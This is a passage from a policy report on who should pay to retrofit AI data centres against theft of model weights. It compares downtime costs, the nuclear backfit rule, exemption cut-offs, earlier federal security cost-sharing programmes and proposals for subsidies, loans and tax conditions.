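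Even if the upgrades cost 5% of the whole investment, a shutdown longer than 73 days would cost more, whichever chips the site has. A regulator that counted only the contractors' bills could therefore miss a large part of the cost.

Daily depreciation probably understates the operator's loss from a shutdown, because the operator has already paid for the chips and loses the income they would have earned. In October 2025 two cloud companies listed a GB200 rack at about $18,000 a day, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. At that price, 100,000 chips would bring in about $25 million a day, and a 30-day shutdown would lose the operator around $760 million in rental income, six times the figure in the table. Customers with long contracts pay less than the list price, so the real loss would be smaller.

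An operator could close one hall at a time. Each chip would still be idle for 30 days, so the total loss of computing would be the same, but the site could keep serving customers. This would help less with a training run that needs every hall at once. The work is cheapest when the operator is replacing its chips, because the racks have to come out anyway.

Downtime can decide whether a retrofit is worth doing. The $200 million upgrade in the earlier example had a total expected benefit of $500 million. If it also meant closing the Vera Rubin site for 30 days, the total cost would be $578 million and the country would be better off without the upgrade. With the same closure at the GB200 site, the total would be $328 million and the upgrade would still be worthwhile.

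### What the law can ask of existing sites

A law could exempt existing sites, phase the requirements in, apply them at each site's next hardware refresh, or require every site to comply in full by a single date. Suppose the Vera Rubin site opens in January 2027, a security law takes effect in January 2028, and the site replaces its chips in January 2031. The upgrade again costs $200 million and requires a 30-day shutdown unless the operator does the work during a refresh.

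| Treatment of the site | Cost of the upgrade | Upgrade complete |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | $0 | Never |
| Full compliance within a year | $578 million | January 2029 |
| Upgrade at the next refresh | $200 million | January 2031 |
| Phase-in, with building work at the refresh | $200 million | In stages, by January 2031 |

Upgrading by the one-year deadline instead of at the refresh costs $378 million more and adds two years of protection. Those two years would be worth $50 million if the upgrade's $500 million benefit were spread evenly over 20 years. They could be worth more if the danger is greater in those years. For example, if the site holds a model in 2029 that a foreign intelligence service badly wants, an upgrade in 2031 would be too late to protect it.

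A single deadline would also make operators compete for the same contractors and could take many sites offline at about the same time. Staggered deadlines would avoid some of this.

A rule tied to the hardware refresh gives operators a reason to delay it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* points out that companies can move older chips to less demanding work, which extends the chips' useful life. Competition will push most leading developers to buy new chips anyway, but the law would need a final compliance deadline for those that do not.

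Because the measures differ, it would be best to phase them in, which would provide some protection early without a long shutdown. Congress could require access rules within months, vetting and basic network separation within a year or two, and shielding at the refresh. If a measure cannot be added to a finished building, such as more stand-off distance, the regulator could accept a substitute or bar the site from holding the most sensitive models.

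### The nuclear backfit rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has dealt with retrofits for decades. Its rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, defines a backfit as a change to a plant, its design or its operating procedures that results from a new rule or a new official interpretation of an old one. Under NRC guidance, backfits can include changes for security as well as safety.

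Before it orders a backfit, the NRC normally has to show in a written analysis that the change would substantially increase protection of the public or national security, and that the added protection justifies the direct and indirect costs. These costs include downtime at a working plant and delay at one under construction. The NRC also considers the plant's age and design, and whether the change is temporary.

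There are three exceptions, under which the NRC does not have to pass the cost test:

- **Compliance:** the plant needs the change to meet its licence, existing rules or the owner's written commitments.
- **Adequate protection:** the plant would not be adequately safe or secure without the change.
- **A new definition of adequate:** the NRC is setting or revising the level of protection that counts as adequate.

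The NRC must still document its reasons, though in an emergency it can act first and document them afterwards. Where several methods would work, the owner can usually choose among them. If the NRC has to prescribe one, it may consider cost in choosing it, provided the result is adequate.

The exceptions can cover security requirements. An NRC table of past rulemakings lists part of one from February 2011, on weapons, background checks and reporting security incidents, under the adequate protection exception. The cost test does not always need a precise estimate of the benefit. The same table shows that the NRC justified part of a 2011 emergency preparedness rule as worth its cost on qualitative grounds.

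The harm from a stolen model is so hard to price that a regulator required to put the benefits in dollars might never be able to order a retrofit. But the regulator might never have to consider the cost if it could call any measure necessary for adequate protection. If Congress copied the rule, it would have to define adequate protection for an AI data centre, or operators and the regulator would fight over the meaning in court. Congress could, for example, define it as protection against criminals and disgruntled employees, and apply the cost test to defences against the most capable states.

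A July 2026 proposal would raise the NRC's threshold for requiring design changes during construction, partly by no longer accepting greater standardisation as a reason to modify a certified design, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In July the agency's chairman expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

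### Building before the rule arrives

For a nuclear plant with a construction permit issued since October 1985, the backfit rule's protection starts on the date of the permit, before the plant is built. This lets a company invest billions in a design without fearing that the requirements will change every year. A company with an early permit can also avoid rules that apply to companies with later permits, unless the NRC can pass the cost test or use an exception.

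An exemption for AI data centres would likewise reward operators for building quickly. An operator that finished its site just before the cut-off would avoid the $100 million net loss in the earlier example, so it would be willing to spend up to that much on overtime and rushed deliveries to meet the deadline. Everyone else would lose the $400 million benefit they would have received from the upgrade.

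If Congress passed a law that exempted every site finished within two years, an AI company that builds quickly could plan a site after the vote and still qualify. Quartz (2026) reported that five data centres of at least one gigawatt were due to come online in 2026, and that xAI aimed to bring one of them, in Memphis, to that size in 12 months. Rushing to meet the deadline might also make a site less secure than it would have been without the law. Dunton describes campuses where one hall is already running while builders work next door, which makes it harder to control who comes and goes.

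Exempt sites would matter less for training as newer ones overtook them. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. If that continued, today's largest site would have a sixteenth of the record capacity in 28 months, and developers would probably train their best models elsewhere. But an old site could still run the newest model for customers, and its owner could fill the building with new chips every few years and keep the exemption for decades.

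Congress could remove most of the reward for rushing construction by setting the cut-off at the date a bill is introduced, so that operators have no time to act before it. It could also limit the exemption to measures that are hard to add later. A company that rushed to finish a building would then avoid the cost of shielding it but would still have to vet the night staff. Because many campuses open in stages, the law should treat each hall separately. Otherwise, an operator could open one small hall before the cut-off and claim the exemption for everything it built on the site afterwards.

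## How earlier federal security rules divided the cost

Someone has to pay to upgrade any site that the law does not exempt. Earlier federal security rules assigned the cost of upgrades to different parties, and the company that paid first often did not bear the cost in the end.

| Who paid first | Where | Who finally bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Nuclear plants | Electricity customers or shareholders, depending on how the plant sells its power |
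| Customers | Electric utilities | Customers |
| The government, as buyer | Defence contracts priced at cost | Taxpayers |
| The government, by reimbursement | Rural telecoms networks, cockpit doors | Mainly taxpayers |
| The firm, with a tax break | Business equipment in general | Mainly the firm |

### Nuclear plants

Nuclear plant owners pay for their own guards and fences, and for most of the budget of their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, excluding certain activities such as general homeland security work. In recent years, fees have covered more than four-fifths of its total budget. Owners pay roughly $5 million a year for each operating reactor, plus around $300 an hour when NRC staff inspect the plant or review an application.

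In states that regulate electricity prices, owners can usually recover these costs from customers. Owners that sell power at market prices have a harder time doing so because they compete with gas plants that don't need such guards. Their shareholders pay whatever the market price does not cover.

Fees give a regulator steady funding, but the companies that pay them cannot switch to a cheaper regulator. Reactor owners complained for years that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget did not shrink as plants closed, and in 2019 Congress capped the annual fee for operating reactors.

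AI data centres could easily afford fees like these. If a regulator cost $200 million a year and split that equally among 50 large sites, each would pay $4 million a year, or about 0.02% of what the Vera Rubin site in the earlier example cost to build. The security measures would cost far more, and under the nuclear model the owner pays for all of them.

### Electricity customers

Many electric utilities need a regulator's approval for their prices. The regulator adds up the utility's reasonable expenses, the yearly depreciation of its equipment and a return on the money it has invested, then sets rates that should bring in the total. Security spending that the regulator accepts is included, so customers pay for it. The utility may have to wait until its next rate review to recover that spending, and it must absorb whatever the regulator rejects.

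This makes a mandate much easier for a utility to accept, but it can also encourage waste. A utility normally earns a return on equipment it owns but not on training or software subscriptions, so it has a reason to prefer a new control room to a better-trained team.

Congress tried to fix that in 2021 by telling FERC, the federal energy regulator, to reward voluntary spending on cybersecurity. FERC first proposed to let utilities earn an extra two percentage points of return on such investments. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, objected. FERC left out the extra points when it issued the final version, *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment*, in April 2023, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Authorizes Targeted Utility Incentive Rate Options for Advanced Cybersecurity Investments* (2023).

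FERC kept a smaller reward, which lets a utility treat some running costs, including training, labour and network monitoring, as investments. For example, a utility that spends $10 million on monitoring would normally collect $10 million from customers and earn no return. Under the rule, it could spread the cost over five years and earn a return on the part it had not yet collected. At an 8% return, customers would pay about $12.4 million in all, though much of the extra $2.4 million would compensate the utility for waiting to recover its money.

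Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven't FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities* (2024) concluded that the incentive rule had so far failed to encourage stronger protection, its main aim. A likely reason is that utilities could already recover sensible security costs, so the rule offered them only a modest return in exchange for more paperwork.

AI data centres could not use either arrangement, because no regulator sets their prices or promises that customers will cover their costs. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Rate Incentives for Cybersecurity Investments* (2023) points out that FERC's reward excludes utilities that sell at market-based rates. AI data centres are in much the same position as those utilities. To copy the system, Congress would have to regulate the price of computing, a far bigger step than regulating its security.

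### Defence contractors

A defence contractor can sometimes charge security costs to the Pentagon. Under federal procurement rules, a cost is "allowable" if it is reasonable, is at least partly for government work and is not in a forbidden category such as fines. When the Pentagon announced its CMMC certification scheme in 2019, it said contractors could treat certification costs as allowable.

How much of their security spending defense contractors recover depends on the contract. If the Pentagon has agreed to pay a contractor's actual costs, the contractor can include a fair share of that spending in its overheads. If the price is fixed, the contractor must include the spending in its bid, and it pays for any requirement it didn't foresee unless the contract lets it ask for more.

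If an AI developer bought the $200 million upgrade from the earlier example, and 5% of its business was Pentagon work priced at cost, it could charge the Pentagon about $10 million and would have to find the other $190 million elsewhere. Many AI developers could not charge even that much. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was for a fixed amount, and commercial cloud services normally have a set price too.

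A company may need its certificate before it can win a contract, so it pays first and recovers nothing if a rival gets the work. This is a particular problem for small suppliers. Reimbursing actual costs also gives contractors less reason to shop around. Auditors can reject an unreasonable bill, but so few companies have built a shielded hall that auditors would struggle to judge whether one should have cost $50 million or $80 million.

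### Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

The closest precedent for a federal retrofit programme is "rip and replace", which pays telecoms companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Congress ordered the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to set it up under a law that took effect in March 2020.

A company can apply for reimbursement if it has ten million customers or fewer and obtained the equipment by 30 June 2020, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2026). The cut-off date stops companies from buying suspect equipment in the hope that taxpayers will pay to replace it. The FCC has opened only one application window, from October 2021 to January 2022.

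Congress set aside $1.9 billion before anyone knew the full cost. Next TV's *FCC Is $3 Billion Short on Rip-and-Replace Funds* reported in July 2022 that companies had asked for $5.6 billion, of which the FCC accepted $4.98 billion. The law gave priority to companies with up to two million customers, but the money covered only 39.5% of their approved costs. A rural carrier with a $10 million project could therefore claim $3.95 million and had to pay the other $6.05 million itself. The only applicant with more than two million customers got nothing at first.

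Many carriers could not cover the rest of the cost. The FCC (2024) told Congress that it had granted 64 deadline extensions by May 2024, 52 of them at least partly because of the shortfall. Some carriers that had replaced only part of their equipment had trouble getting the old and new parts to work together. MeriTalk reported that there were 139 extensions by November, and that half of the recipients said they could not finish without more federal money. Lennighan (2024) reported in *Industry wades in as Rosenworcel again asks for Rip and Replace cash* that, according to a trade association for smaller carriers, some had already shut down parts of their networks in places with no other provider.

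In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury, which raised funding for the smaller companies to 100% of their approved estimates. By 15 June 2026, more than six years after the law, recipients had certified that 53 of the 126 projects for smaller companies were complete, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). That was up from 13 the previous December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). In their latest updates, about 35% of recipients reported trouble getting equipment, 15% labour shortages, 15% bad weather and 11% problems with permits or access to sites.

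The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026, helped by a radio spectrum auction that raised $3.572 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). Taxpayers still bore the cost, because spectrum belongs to the public and money from selling it normally goes to the Treasury.

There is little sign of fraud. The FCC checks invoices against a catalogue of typical prices, can inspect the work, and can demand all of its money back from a company that breaks the rules and does not fix the violation. It has classed fewer than 0.1% of payments as improper, though a proper payment can still buy something more expensive than the network needed.

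AI data centres could use a programme like this because it does not depend on regulated prices. The main lesson is to survey the sites and estimate the cost before fixing the budget, then provide all the money before the deadlines start to run. Checking which costs qualify would be harder than it was for telecoms, where an inspector can identify a Huawei radio from its label and confirm that it has been removed. A data centre operator replacing its servers anyway could describe part of an ordinary refresh as a security upgrade. A list of eligible measures, such as shielding and separate management networks, would limit such claims.

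### Cockpit doors

The government moved much faster after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In January 2002, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to fit intruder-resistant and bullet-resistant cockpit doors by 9 April 2003 (Federal Register, 2002). The airlines met the deadline.

The doors typically cost two to three times the FAA's official estimate. The FAA expected each door to cost $12,000 to $17,000 and the airlines' total bill to be $92.3 million to $120.7 million over ten years, according to FreightWaves. Airlines expected $20,000 to $26,000 for smaller jets, FlightGlobal reported, and some manufacturers complained that Boeing's deal with a preferred supplier was driving out cheaper competitors. A door typically ended up costing $30,000 to $50,000, according to Breaking Travel News' *Airlines Meet FAA's Door Deadline*.

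Federal help was smaller and slower than the airlines had been led to expect. In October 2001, CNN Money's *United, Northwest fix doors* reported that about $500 million would be available for permanent changes to cockpit doors. Aviation Week's *Cockpit Door Reimbursements Slow, Uncertain* later described the money as "only trickling in". The airlines received $97 million in April 2003 and then another $100 million, according to Business Travel News' *TSA Grants Airlines $100 Million For Cockpit Door Fortification*.

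Those payments covered about 5,800 American aircraft. At $30,000 to $50,000 each, the doors would have cost between $174 million and $290 million, so the $197 million probably paid for most of the hardware. Airlines or their passengers paid the rest. Foreign airlines had to fit the same doors to about 4,200 aircraft and received no payment.

The airlines finished on time even though the money arrived late, while many telecoms projects stalled. Penalties were part of the reason. An airline could not fly passengers without the new doors, but a telecoms carrier that missed its deadline could ask for an extension. Airlines could also order the same door for hundreds of similar aircraft. AI data centres vary more, so their operators would find it harder to buy a standard part and fit it overnight.

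The FAA limited the cost of securing cockpits by leaving the hardest work to new aircraft designs. Some people wanted the walls around cockpit doors to be as strong as the doors, and others wanted a second door. The FAA wrote in *Security Considerations on the Flightdeck of Transport Category Airplanes* (2005) that strengthening the walls of existing aircraft would be very difficult and expensive for a small gain in security, so it planned to require stronger walls only in new designs. A law on AI data centres could similarly pay for better doors and vetting at old sites and require full shielding only at new ones.

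The door programme set no limit on an airline's size. American Airlines, with the biggest fleet, received $22.2 million of the second payment, and Chicago Express Airlines received $6,850. Under the same rule, most of a federal retrofit fund for AI data centres would go to a few of the largest technology companies. The telecoms programme's customer limit would exclude those companies, but they would then have to pay for retrofits at the sites that hold many of the most valuable models.

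### Tax write-offs

A company normally deducts the cost of equipment from its taxable profits over several years. "Bonus depreciation" lets it deduct some or all of that cost at once. Congress restored the 100% deduction in 2025 for property that companies start using after 19 January of that year, according to BDO's *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*.

An immediate deduction benefits an operator only by bringing its tax savings forward. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, a $200 million upgrade would cut a profitable operator's taxes by $42 million whether it deducted the cost at once or over five years. If the operator would otherwise make five equal yearly deductions, and values money at 8% a year, getting the savings sooner is worth about $5.8 million. The operator in the worked example needed $100 million to break even on the upgrade. A write-off for security equipment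 alone would therefore change few decisions, and most eligible equipment already qualifies for immediate deduction.

The write-off would be a much stronger incentive if a company could lose it for the whole site. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S.5054), which would deny bonus depreciation for any property used in an AI data centre unless the site had a Gold or Platinum certificate from LEED, a rating system for green buildings. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency could also approve an equivalent standard. The bill has no security condition, but Congress could use the same design and require a security certificate instead.

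The Vera Rubin site in the earlier example has 100,000 chips in racks worth about $12.6 billion. Under the same tax assumptions, deducting that sum immediately is worth about $365 million more than deducting it over five years. The operator would lose $100 million on the security upgrade, so it would buy the upgrade to keep the immediate deduction. If the work also required a 30-day shutdown, the loss would rise to $478 million, and the operator would give up the immediate deduction instead.

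S.5054 would apply only to property that companies start using after it becomes law. An existing site would keep the deductions it had already taken, but its owner would need a certificate to write off its next set of chips immediately. A retrofit is also cheapest when new chips are being installed. LEED has a version for buildings already in use, and a security scheme would need one too.

Taxpayers would pay nothing extra compared with current law, because the bill would only attach a condition to an existing tax break. But the condition would have little immediate effect on a developer with no profits to tax. It could also punish the wrong company, because S.5054 covers "any property used in an AI data center". A cloud company with chips in a rented building could lose its write-off because the landlord had not earned the certificate. King & Spalding expects that LEED certification could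 become an important tax assumption in data centre projects, and advises companies to consider how leases and financing documents should deal with the bill's other duties.

The tax break may end before Congress can make it conditional on security. In August 2026 Senator Wyden, a Democrat, proposed ending 100% bonus depreciation for new data centres, on the grounds that companies are building them anyway (Wyden, 2026).

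### Leases and cloud contracts

Private contracts can shift the cost from whoever is billed first to somebody else. In many commercial leases, the tenant pays a share of the building's running costs, such as insurance, maintenance and guards. The landlord usually pays for major building work, but leases often make an exception for work that a new law requires. The landlord can then spread the cost over the life of the improvement and charge tenants for each year they stay.

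Suppose a new law requires the $200 million upgrade, which should last ten years. Ignoring interest, the yearly cost is $20 million. A developer that rents 60% of the site would owe $12 million a year. If its lease had four years left, it would pay $48 million of its $120 million share, and the owner would have to recover the other $72 million from later tenants or pay it itself.

An owner that made the same upgrade voluntarily might not be able to charge existing tenants for it until their leases ended, when it could try to recover the cost through higher rent. A mandatory standard can therefore shift part of the cost to tenants under existing leases, depending on how the leases are worded. A clause that covers only "changes in law" might not apply to a new condition in a federal contract, because the owner was free to refuse it.

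Cloud companies can usually raise their list prices, but many large customers have contracts that fix their price for one or more years. Unless those contracts allow an increase, the cloud company pays for the upgrade until they expire. It may also owe customers refunds for the time their machines are offline because of the work.

The price rise could be small. A $200 million upgrade spread over four years and 100,000 chips costs $500 per chip per year, or about 6 cents for each hour of use. At the October 2025 list price for NVIDIA's GB200 system, an hour on one chip cost about $10.40, so the operator could recover the whole cost by raising its price by a little over half a percent if it rented out every chip all the time. Under a mandate, customers could not avoid the increase by moving to a domestic rival.

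## Whether the government should subsidise compliance

Taxpayers have some reason to help pay for security upgrades, because operators with empty data halls or fixed-price contracts could not easily recover the cost, and most of the benefit goes to people who do not rent chips. They would have little reason to help if every operator could cover the cost by raising its prices half a percent.

Few people have taken a public position on who should pay for that security. IFP wants the government to offer faster permits and help with power to companies that invest in it. IAPS wants public money for research on new defences. Representative Erin Houchin proposed in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) that the Pentagon build and test secure data centres itself. Nobody appears to have proposed a federal fund to reimburse private operators for retrofits. The wider argument over data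 centre subsidies is mostly about tax breaks, public land and electricity, and security rarely comes up.

### Reasons to use public money

The main reason to subsidise compliance is that the whole country benefits. In the worked example, a $100 million payment was enough to secure a $400 million benefit for everyone else. Defending against foreign governments is also normally the government's job, which is why nuclear plants do not have to do it.

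This reasoning supports subsidising some measures but not others, much as a bank buys its own vault but relies on taxpayer-funded police. Operators could pay for protection against criminals and disgruntled employees, roughly up to RAND's SL3, and taxpayers could share the cost of defences against states. The two kinds of measure would be hard to separate, because some, such as a separate management network, keep out both criminals and spies. Operators would have a strong incentive to classify these as defences against states.

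A second reason is fairness to companies that invested before the rules changed. An operator that signed a ten-year lease in 2023 may have set a rent that covered only ordinary guards and fences. Compensation could also reassure investors. IFP points out that investors in energy projects often demand a higher return when they cannot predict costs and delays, including those that regulators cause. If similar worries added half a percentage point to the return investors wanted on a $10 billion data centre, the operator would need another $50 million a year.

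The fairness argument for subsidies is much weaker for a site designed in 2026 than for one designed in 2023, because companies have known since at least July 2025, when the AI Action Plan came out, that the government was interested in stricter standards. If Congress promised to compensate everyone, builders could safely ignore a rule they expected.

Small operators may also be unable to pay, like some rural carriers in the telecoms programme. But an AI developer can usually move its model to another data centre, whereas a rural customer may have no other phone company. If a small operator cannot afford to protect frontier weights, the government could bar it from holding them but let it keep its other customers, at almost no cost to taxpayers. Developers would then have fewer places to rent, and the largest cloud companies would face less competition.

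Finally, a subsidy might speed up adoption, because operators would have less reason to fight a new rule or delay the work. But experience with the cockpit doors and the telecoms programme suggests that a firm deadline matters at least as much as a subsidy.

### Power and permits in return for security

In IFP's proposed Special Compute Zones, companies would pay for their own defences. In IFP's view, faster access to energy is the most valuable thing the government can offer in return, and it would let a company spend heavily on security without falling behind its rivals.

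Unlike a cash grant, this would not require the government to decide what a shielded hall should have cost, and it would give the company a reason to build it cheaply.

Taxpayers would still take on some risk, because IFP wants the government to help finance power technologies that private investors consider uncertain. IFP acknowledges that energy projects typically take longer to pay for themselves than an AI data centre lasts. If the data centre closed early, a publicly financed power plant could lose its main customer with much of its debt unpaid. The plant might find other buyers on the grid, but perhaps at a lower price.

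IFP also writes that computing firms can afford large energy investments but that uncertainty holds them back. If so, faster and more predictable permits would help the richest firms more than cheap loans would.

### Reasons to make companies pay

The biggest AI companies can afford security upgrades. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so a $200 million upgrade would equal about eight hours of that spending. This is a good reason to mandate upgrades rather than subsidise them. But without a mandate or a subsidy, even a rich company will turn down an upgrade that loses it money.

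Opponents of a subsidy can also argue that whoever profits from a hazard should bear its cost. A developer that trains a model useful to foreign hackers creates something worth stealing and earns money from it. If taxpayers pay to guard the model, computing sells for less than its full cost and companies build more data centres than they otherwise would. Supporters of a subsidy can reply that the thief, not the developer, causes the harm, but nuclear plant owners have to pay for their own guards even though the harm they guard against would be caused by terrorists.

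Subsidies can reward companies for waiting. Suppose two operators each need a $200 million upgrade. One buys it in 2027, and the other waits until 2029, when the government offers to pay half. The operator that upgraded first pays $100 million more than its rival. Even a 50% chance of such a grant would make waiting worth $50 million on average, not counting the risk of a breach in the meantime. A long debate in Congress about a subsidy could therefore delay upgrades that companies would have bought anyway.

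Congress could remove the incentive to delay retrofits by promising at the start that any future grant would also cover qualifying work finished after a bill is introduced, though some of the money would then go to operators that had already done the work.

Operators may also inflate their claims. If the government reimburses half of each bill, an operator saves only 50 cents for every dollar it negotiates off the price, and it may claim ordinary equipment as a security expense. A fixed payment for a result, such as a hall that passes a simulated attack, would remove much of the incentive to inflate the bill. The government would still need a reasonable estimate of the cost to set the payment.

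### The AI Now Institute's position

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the big technology companies, opposes federal support for the AI industry in general. It wants Congress to repeal tax breaks, including the immediate write-off for data centre equipment, and to stop agencies from leasing public land to private developers. It says the government has already begun to bail out the industry, for example by backing a $1 billion loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will power Microsoft's data centres.

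The institute's federal proposals do not cover who should pay for security. The institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a company or industry from collapsing, so a grant to help a profitable company shield a data hall would not count as one. The grant would still conflict with the institute's broader opposition to subsidies. Much of IFP's plan would too, because the institute objects to federal land deals and counts faster permits as assistance.

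The AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* recommends strict terms for existing federal support but says Congress should not use them to justify new funding. Companies that broke the terms would automatically repay money in proportion to the breach. Officials would check compliance against independent records, such as audited invoices, instead of accepting a company's word. Limits on eligibility would apply to the parent company and all its subsidiaries together.

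These rules would work well for a security grant, whatever one thinks of the institute's wider aims. Without the rule on parent companies, for instance, a large technology company could set up a subsidiary for each building and have each one apply as a small operator.

The institute also wants to stop subsidised companies from buying back their own shares. It cites BAE Systems, which received a $35 million federal award for chipmaking during a multibillion-dollar buyback. The buyback suggests that BAE could have paid for the work itself, though it might not have done so without the award.

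### Making data centres pay their own way

Making data centres cover what they cost the electricity grid has much broader support. Large technology companies pledged in 2026 to pay these costs for their own sites. That September, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act 417–3 under a fast-track procedure that required a two-thirds majority, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* (2026).

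Senator Jon Husted had introduced a Senate version, S.5028, in July. According to *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions* (Jones, 2026), it would set a federal standard under which very large electricity users pay the full incremental cost of the power plants and lines they need. This is the amount the utility would not have spent without them. If a new data centre needed $300 million of equipment, for example, its owner would pay all of it. Otherwise, a utility with a million customers could pass the cost on to them, at an average of $300 each.

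A Democratic senator blocked the proposal the day after the House vote (Weaver, 2026, *Senate Democrat blocks data center electricity costs bill*), and it failed again in the Senate on 30 September. Democrats called it little more than political messaging before the midterms, according to National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026).

Jones describes the disagreement as mainly about whether Congress or state regulators should divide the costs. Many states are already moving in the bill's direction by setting special electricity rates for very large users. Howland (2026) reported in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* that the consultancy ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" that change.

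The industry's objections were also partly about details. Davidson (2026) reports in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* that data centre companies opposed late changes to the House bill. In *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation agreed that users of at least 100 megawatts should pay for the upgrades they need, but objected to singling out data centres.

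None of this shows what Congress thinks about security costs. A new power line mainly serves the data centre, and without a rule other customers might have to pay for it, whereas a security upgrade mainly protects other people but the data centre pays for it. Someone could consistently want Amazon to pay for its own power line and want taxpayers to help pay for keeping out Chinese spies. But a politician who had just voted to protect households from data centre costs might find that hard to explain to voters. IFP's proposal to speed up permits would be easier to defend than its proposal to help finance power plants.

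### Paying for research, testing and vetting

The government could pay for things that many sites can use and leave each operator to pay for its own building. IAPS takes this approach to research and wants the government to fund work on protecting chips from attackers who measure their emissions, securing hardware supply chains and preventing the theft of model weights.

Under the IAPS plan, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, would hire two programme managers, one for AI hardware security and one for physical supply chains. IAPS also suggests prizes, research grants for small businesses and flexible agreements that avoid some of the usual procurement rules.

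A company has little reason to pay for research that its rivals can copy, but copying is an advantage when the government pays, because a better chip design could protect every new site. Funding research also gives operators no reason to delay upgrades they can already buy. It would do less for existing sites, which might not get the improved chips until their next hardware refresh, and it would not pay for fences or shielding.

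Houchin's amendment to the annual defence bill, as she filed it in June 2026, went beyond research. It would have required the Pentagon to build and test data centres secure enough to resist attacks by foreign states. The Pentagon would have consulted the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and built prototypes of clusters that only run finished models and are designed to prevent anyone from extracting or altering the weights. It would also have estimated the cost of building or retrofitting secure sites, and reported to Congress within a year. Congress would need such an estimate to set a sensible budget for any subsidy.

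The House adopted a much smaller measure. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a summary of the amendments, describes Houchin's amendment as an instruction to assess existing security frameworks and tools for AI data centres against the risk of foreign espionage, and does not mention construction, prototypes or cost estimates. The House approved the amendment by voice vote as part of a group, then passed the whole bill 216 to 212, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026).

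The research provisions of the negotiated bill that the U.S. House of Representatives published on 8 December do not include Houchin's original programme, though the smaller assessment could still be elsewhere in the bill. The provisions do include a pilot programme for prizes and a measure to help DARPA attract experts. Both resemble parts of the IAPS plan, but neither has AI hardware in its title.

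Staff vetting is probably the cheapest help the government could offer. The watchlist checks under the lapsed chemical security programme cost about $8 per person. A search for links to foreign intelligence services would cost more, but even at 100 times the price, vetting 1,000 people at a data centre would cost $800,000. Operators cannot buy this service from anyone else. The House Republican Cloakroom lists an amendment from Representative Ronny Jackson that would have the Pentagon give its AI contractors voluntary guidance on insider threats and espionage. The guidance would help contractors decide whom to check, but would not give them access to the government's files.

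### Limited aid for compliance

No organisation appears to have proposed the following schemes for AI data centres, but governments use similar ones elsewhere.

**Aid for small or older sites.** The government could limit aid to companies below a certain revenue or sites designed before a certain date. This would keep most of the money from going to the largest technology companies. But aid to a small operator may benefit a rich tenant. If a leading AI developer rents the whole building, it has the most to lose from a theft and could pay a higher rent for better security. The government could require tenants above a certain size to contribute before providing any aid.

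**Loans.** Suppose a small operator can borrow $200 million from a bank at 9% interest, and the government offers the same loan at 4%. Over ten years, its yearly payments would fall from about $31 million to $25 million. The savings would be worth around $42 million today, less than the $100 million needed to get the operator in the worked example to upgrade voluntarily. A loan could still make a mandate affordable for an operator that no bank would lend to, though taxpayers would lose money if the operator went bankrupt.

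The president may already be able to offer such loans under the Defense Production Act, which allows financial support for industries that national defence depends on. In July the House voted to renew the act as part of the defence bill, according to the House Republican Cloakroom.

The government could pay a share of the cost for operators that finish early, and reduce that share each year. Under a mandate, the share could be fairly small. If an operator discounts future costs at 8% a year, delaying a $200 million upgrade by two years saves it about $29 million, so a 15% share would be enough to make it act now. That works for vetting and most network changes. Unless the operator did the work during a hardware refresh, it would not work for an upgrade that requires a 30-day shutdown at the Vera Rubin site, because waiting would save the operator more than $400 million, and no reasonable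 early payment would outweigh that.

### Three sites

The right policy depends on the site. The table compares the options for three hypothetical sites: a new campus that a rich cloud company is still designing, an old $500 million campus that a small operator rents to several tenants, and a data centre that runs AI models for the military under a Pentagon contract.

| Policy | Rich company's new site | Small operator's old site | Site serving the military |
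|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate with no aid | Affordable | Operator may have to give up frontier models | Pentagon may pay through the contract price |
| Grant for half the cost | Mostly a gift if the work is mandatory | Helps, if the operator can find the other half | Pentagon could pay twice |
| Power and permits for security | Strong incentive | Little use unless the site expands | Useful for new sites |
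| Research, testing and vetting | Useful against foreign states | Useful, but leaves the building costs | Very useful |
| Aid for small or old sites | Not eligible | Most of the benefit | Depends on the owner and the site's age |
| Government loan | Unnecessary | Makes a mandate easier to afford | Useful if the contract lasts long enough to repay it |
| Shrinking cost share | Little effect, since security can be part of the design | Speeds up vetting and network changes | Less useful than a contract deadline |

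A cash subsidy is hardest to justify for a new site. The company building it can include shielding and separate networks in the design, which avoids the extra cost of a retrofit, and it knows that rules may be coming. The most useful government help would be things the company cannot buy, such as intelligence about foreign hackers.

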